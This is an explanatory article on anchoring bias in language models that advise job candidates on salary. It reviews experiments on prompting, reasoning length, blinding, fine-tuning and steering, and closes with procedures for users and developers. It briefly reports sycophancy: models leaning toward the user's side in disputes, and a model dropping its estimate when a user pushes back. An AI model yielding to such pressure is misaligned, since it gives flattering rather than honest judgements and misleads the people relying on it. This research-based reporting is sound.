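Suppose the candidate counters $10,000 lower than they otherwise would have, and the employer meets them halfway. The starting salary is then $5,000 lower. If the salary rises by 3% a year, the gap also grows by 3% a year, reaching about $6,500 in the tenth year. The total over ten years is

$5,000 × (1.03¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $57,300

This is before tax and not adjusted for inflation. If prices also rise by 3% a year, the loss is worth $50,000 in today's money.

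Published figures are often larger because they cover a whole career. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that MBA graduates who did not negotiate started on $6,450 less on average, and calculates that this gap could add up to about $779,000 over 40 years with 5% annual raises. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the gap lasts through every promotion and change of employer. If the candidate in the example moved after three years to a firm that paid the market rate regardless of previous salary, the loss would stop at about $15,500.

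## Ways of reducing the shift

The simplest way to keep an employer's offer from shifting the model's advice to a candidate would be to tell the model to ignore the number. This has had little effect in most tests, and having the model reason for longer has had mixed results. Leaving the number out of the conversation is safer, because a number the model never receives can't affect its advice, but researchers have tested this only for other kinds of bias.

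### Telling the model to ignore the number

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tried several prompts on 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like share prices, temperatures and flight times. The questions come from the experiment in which people had an average anchoring index of 0.61. Lou and Sun asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question 30 times per condition.

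Every prompt contained one background hint. For example, a question about the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa included the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F. The anchored versions added a low or a high number. On most questions, the added number was another fact, such as a share's recent low or high. On 12 questions, it was someone's prediction, such as 60°F from Tom or 76°F from Sally. These predictions had by far the most consistent influence.

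Lou and Sun tested their remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o with those 12 questions. They asked the models to reason step by step, to state general principles before answering, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on their reasoning and correct it. The table gives average anchoring indices calculated from their results, using means rather than medians.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
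| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

No remedy made a useful difference, and with only 12 questions, the small increases could be due to chance. Following a prediction isn't always a mistake, since Tom might know something about the weather. But a model that follows it after being told to ignore it has failed to follow instructions. The "ignore" prompt also asked the model to explain its principles, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of telling it to ignore the prediction.

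In a published peer review, Aksoy (2025) objects that Lou and Sun ran dozens of significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, tested only OpenAI's models, and gave little reason to expect these remedies to work. The missing correction hardly matters here, because most of the differences on the 12 questions were far too large to be due to chance. Testing only OpenAI's models is a more serious problem, and all three models are now old.

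Huang and colleagues found similar results when they tried remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with their SynAnchors questions. Asking the models to think carefully raised the share of questions that counted as anchored from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama and from 40% to 43% in Qwen. Giving them another turn to improve their answers raised it to 38.4% in Llama and 48% in Qwen. A second attempt has an obvious weakness, because the model's context then includes both the anchor and its own anchored answer.

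Instructions can also backfire on a broader range of biases. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three larger models to think carefully and use only objective facts. Across 30 judgement biases, including anchoring, this lowered the share of answers that matched the model's answer to a neutral prompt by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The effect varied widely between biases, so the average doesn't establish that the instruction makes anchoring worse.

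Newer models also have trouble ignoring non-numeric context. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, showed six leading models photographs of the same necklace, which had cost $2.43. Depending on the model, the estimated price was up to 3.57 times as high in another setting as in a recycling yard. An instruction to ignore the clothes and setting reduced the effect by about 23% in one model and not detectably in the others. The experiment had only about ten sessions per model and condition, so it could easily have missed modest improvements.

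### Adding a number on the other side

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, one prediction raised GPT-4's answer and the other lowered it, and giving both returned it almost exactly to the original. On the question whose figures match the Ottawa example, GPT-4 answered 68.5 with both predictions and 68 with neither.

On the other four questions, both predictions shifted the answer in the same direction, and the remedy failed. In one case GPT-4 answered 6 without a prediction, 9 or 11.7 with one prediction (while reasoning step by step), and 10 with both. That is close to the midpoint of 9 and 11.7, so the model may have been averaging the effects of the two predictions. The original answers weren't free of anchors either, since GPT-4's answer of 68 was the temperature in the background hint.

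The job candidate has a $95,000 offer and a $100,000 offer from another firm. Both are below the $120,000 baseline, so mentioning both might keep the model's valuation low. The candidate could also mention $145,000 to balance the $95,000 offer, but choosing the right number requires already knowing roughly what the job is worth. Asking the model to produce several estimates is no more dependable, because in Jhang's experiment this reduced anchoring in one open model and increased it in another.

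### Longer reasoning

If models anchor because they answer too hastily, more reasoning should reduce the shift. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The study used 30 management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five of them about anchoring, with ten runs per condition. Where the model allowed it, Kraishan limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

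The score was the shift toward the anchor as a share of the whole answer scale:

Score = (average answer with the anchor − average answer without it) ÷ length of the scale

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift toward the anchor. The sign of the score here is reversed for anchors that should pull answers down, so a positive score always means movement toward the anchor. All seven models had positive scores, from 0.11 in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The average was 0.163, which is a shift of about 16 percentage points on a question about what percentage of a budget to spend.

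But the models did much less extra reasoning than the higher limits allowed. Claude used an average of 437 tokens at the 1,024 limit and 620 at the 8,192 limit. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and used little more at the higher ones. The experiment is evidence that a few hundred more tokens don't help, but it didn't test the much longer reasoning that current models can do on hard problems.

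In simulated bargaining, by contrast, a high opening offer cost the reasoning model QwQ less than its non-reasoning counterpart, though Takenami and colleagues found no such advantage for o1 unless the buyer also had a warning. Those buyers knew their target price, which gave them another number to reason from, while the scenarios in Kraishan's study may have offered less to weigh against the anchor. Bargaining is closer to the candidate's situation, but Kraishan's comparison is cleaner for Claude and GPT-5.1 because the same model answered with and without reasoning. Neither result justifies trusting a valuation just because the model reasoned about it at length.

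The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Huang and colleagues had models set out a standard for judging the question and then answer in a second step. The share of comparison questions that counted as anchored fell from 38.3% to 19% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. However, the anchored share of slot-machine questions rose from 29% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. As in their main results, some of that rise could come from erratic answers rather than stronger anchoring.

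Kraishan also tried adding one line that told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the average shift on all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015, or about a tenth. With five scenarios, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

### Leaving the number out

A user can keep a $95,000 offer from affecting the model's answer by asking in a new conversation that never mentions the offer. An instruction to "ignore the $95,000" repeats the number and leaves it in the prompt, so the model has to estimate what it would have said without it.

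Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared these approaches for race and gender. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions that varied the applicant's race and gender. A blinded version left both out. They then measured how far each answer was from the blinded one, in log-odds:

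| Instruction, with race and gender in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they also changed the answers in other ways, often making "yes" more likely for everyone. Similarly, a salary adviser told to pretend it never saw the offer might stop shifting its answer toward $95,000 but still not recommend the $120,000 it would have given in a new conversation.

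Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer a fresh copy of it had given to the redacted prompt. Both models usually adopted that answer, which brought them closer to the blinded decisions than any instruction had, and the significant race and gender biases disappeared. The researchers supplied correctly redacted prompts for this test, but when the models redacted prompts themselves, they sometimes left in clues such as "he" or "she". A redacted salary prompt could similarly reveal the offer if it still said that the offer was 5% less than another firm's $100,000.

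The method worked less well against sycophancy. The models judged 60 disputes between the user and someone else, after seeing the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. It therefore still had some bias toward the user, but this was much smaller than the bias against the user that resulted from only telling it not to be sycophantic.

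A blinded estimate also protects the candidate only while they keep using it. If they paste the offer into the same conversation and ask whether the model is sure, the model may abandon its first figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually did this when users challenged its T-shirt price with a plausible alternative. The candidate should therefore write the estimate down and replace it with a later answer only if there is a good reason.

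Leaving the offer out also removes any real information it carries, which the candidate can add back with the updating formula. In the earlier example, correcting for the employer's habit of opening low reduced the estimate from $120,000 to $118,000. Doing this as a separate calculation limits the offer's influence to a weight the candidate has chosen, although that weight is still a guess.

Blinding does not make the estimate accurate either. When Lee photographed the necklace lying flat with no person in the picture, the models' estimates were still 7.8 to 18.7 times its cost.

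### Changing the model itself

Developers can also try to train the shift away. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their two small models on the models' own unbiased conversations. On questions held back from training, the overall share that counted as anchored fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 33.3% in Llama and from 40% to 37% in Qwen. The share among comparison questions didn't change in either model. They also tried choosing words by contrasting an early layer's predictions with the final layer's, which gave inconsistent results.

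Activation steering changes a model's internal values while it is producing an answer. In *CogBias*, the researchers averaged the activations from prompts that encouraged a bias and from matched prompts that discouraged it, and took the difference as the bias direction v. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations h at a chosen layer:

New activations = h − αv

Across Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, steering reduced the bias score for judgement tasks by an average of 27.9%. The score combines 30 biases, so the size of the effect on anchoring is unknown.

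*CogBias* reports that random directions worked about as well as the learned direction in control tests. At the same strength, the learned direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121 and random directions by 0.111. For Qwen, the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. Disturbing the model in any direction may make it respond less to the bias in the prompt, perhaps because it responds less to the prompt in general.

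Steering against judgement biases also damaged Qwen's other abilities, lowering its scores on 25 benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points. Llama lost almost nothing, but the researchers measured its abilities at an α of 0.1, whereas its best result on judgement biases needed an α of 2.6. These results therefore don't show whether Llama would keep its other abilities with the full reduction in bias.

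Any such repair also needs retesting after further training, because Owusu and colleagues found that further training can change the connections that carry an anchor's influence. Training a model to resist suggested numbers could also make it ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off with sycophancy.

### Adding market data

Salary data for similar jobs ought to help, because an adviser who already knows a lot should move less when an offer arrives. If a salary survey is as accurate as the candidate's own estimate and independent of it, averaging the two cuts the typical error from $10,000 to about $7,100, as in the earlier example. With offers that miss by $20,000, the proper weight on the offer becomes

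w = 7,100² ÷ (7,100² + 20,000²) ≈ 0.11

This is just over half the original 0.2. The calculation gives the weight a rational adviser would use, but a language model may use a larger one.

In the closest experiment, Huang and colleagues gave their models helpful background knowledge that did not include the answer. The share of questions that counted as anchored rose from 34.7% to 50.5% in Llama and stayed at 40% in Qwen. On slot-machine questions alone, Llama's share rose from 29% to 62.2%. General background for a trivia question is different from ten recent salaries for the same job, and larger models may use such background better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any relevant text will weaken an anchor's effect.

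There seems to be no published test of whether market data or search results reduce the effect of a suggested price. The T-shirt brief contained competitors' prices, and both models' answers still moved toward the suggested ones. A search can also return the number the user left out, for instance if the employer has published the salary range for the job. The best reason to look up salaries is that the data can correct a bad baseline, whether or not it weakens the anchor.

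### A procedure for users

1. Ask for a valuation in a new conversation, with the assistant's memory switched off. Describe the job, but leave out the offer, your current salary and the figure you have in mind. Christian and Mazor's results support using a fresh conversation instead of an instruction to ignore something. Applying them to salaries rests on reasoning alone.

2. Repeat the question in several new conversations and write down the middle answer and the range. Owusu and Feldman found that less certain models shift more, but using the range as a guide to certainty rests on reasoning alone.

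3. Compare the result with pay for similar jobs. Knowledge reduces anchoring in people, and models' unanchored salary estimates can differ by thousands of dollars. No experiment has established that this makes a model resist an offer.

4. Adjust the estimate for the offer yourself, allowing for the employer's reason to open low. The formula gives a sensible size for the change if its assumptions hold, but this step rests on reasoning alone.

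5. Fix your target price and reservation price before asking about tactics. Use a separate conversation for the counteroffer and give the model your target. Focusing on a target helped people in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, and high openings did less damage to model buyers whose prompts combined a warning with advice to focus on theirs.

6. If the model later lowers its valuation, ask which new fact justifies the change. Keep your original figure if the only new fact is that somebody named a lower number. The T-shirt experiment shows why the first figure needs protecting, but the test for when to change it rests on reasoning alone.

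### A procedure for developers

1. Have a fresh copy of the model value the job from a prompt without the offer, and check the redaction with a separate program. Christian and Mazor found that models left clues when they wrote their own redacted prompts. A program that searches for leaked salary figures is an untested addition, so that part rests on reasoning alone.

2. Show the user the blinded valuation next to the recommended counteroffer, and record every case in which the main model overrides it. Christian and Mazor used such overrides to detect remaining bias. Whether users would make better decisions with both figures in front of them is a matter of reasoning alone.

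3. Don't rely on an instruction to ignore the offer or on a higher reasoning limit. Lou and Sun's results and Kraishan's count against them. A line that makes the model restate the numbers is worth testing, and so is a two-step prompt, provided that the test includes irrelevant numbers.

4. Use the kind of test described earlier, with high and low offers, the same figures from several sources, and separate questions for the valuation and the counteroffer. Repeat it after every model update, because the connections that carry an anchor's influence can change.

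5. Before using fine-tuning or steering, measure the reduction in anchoring and the loss of other abilities at the same strength, and compare steering with random directions. The results in *CogBias* look much better without those checks than with them.
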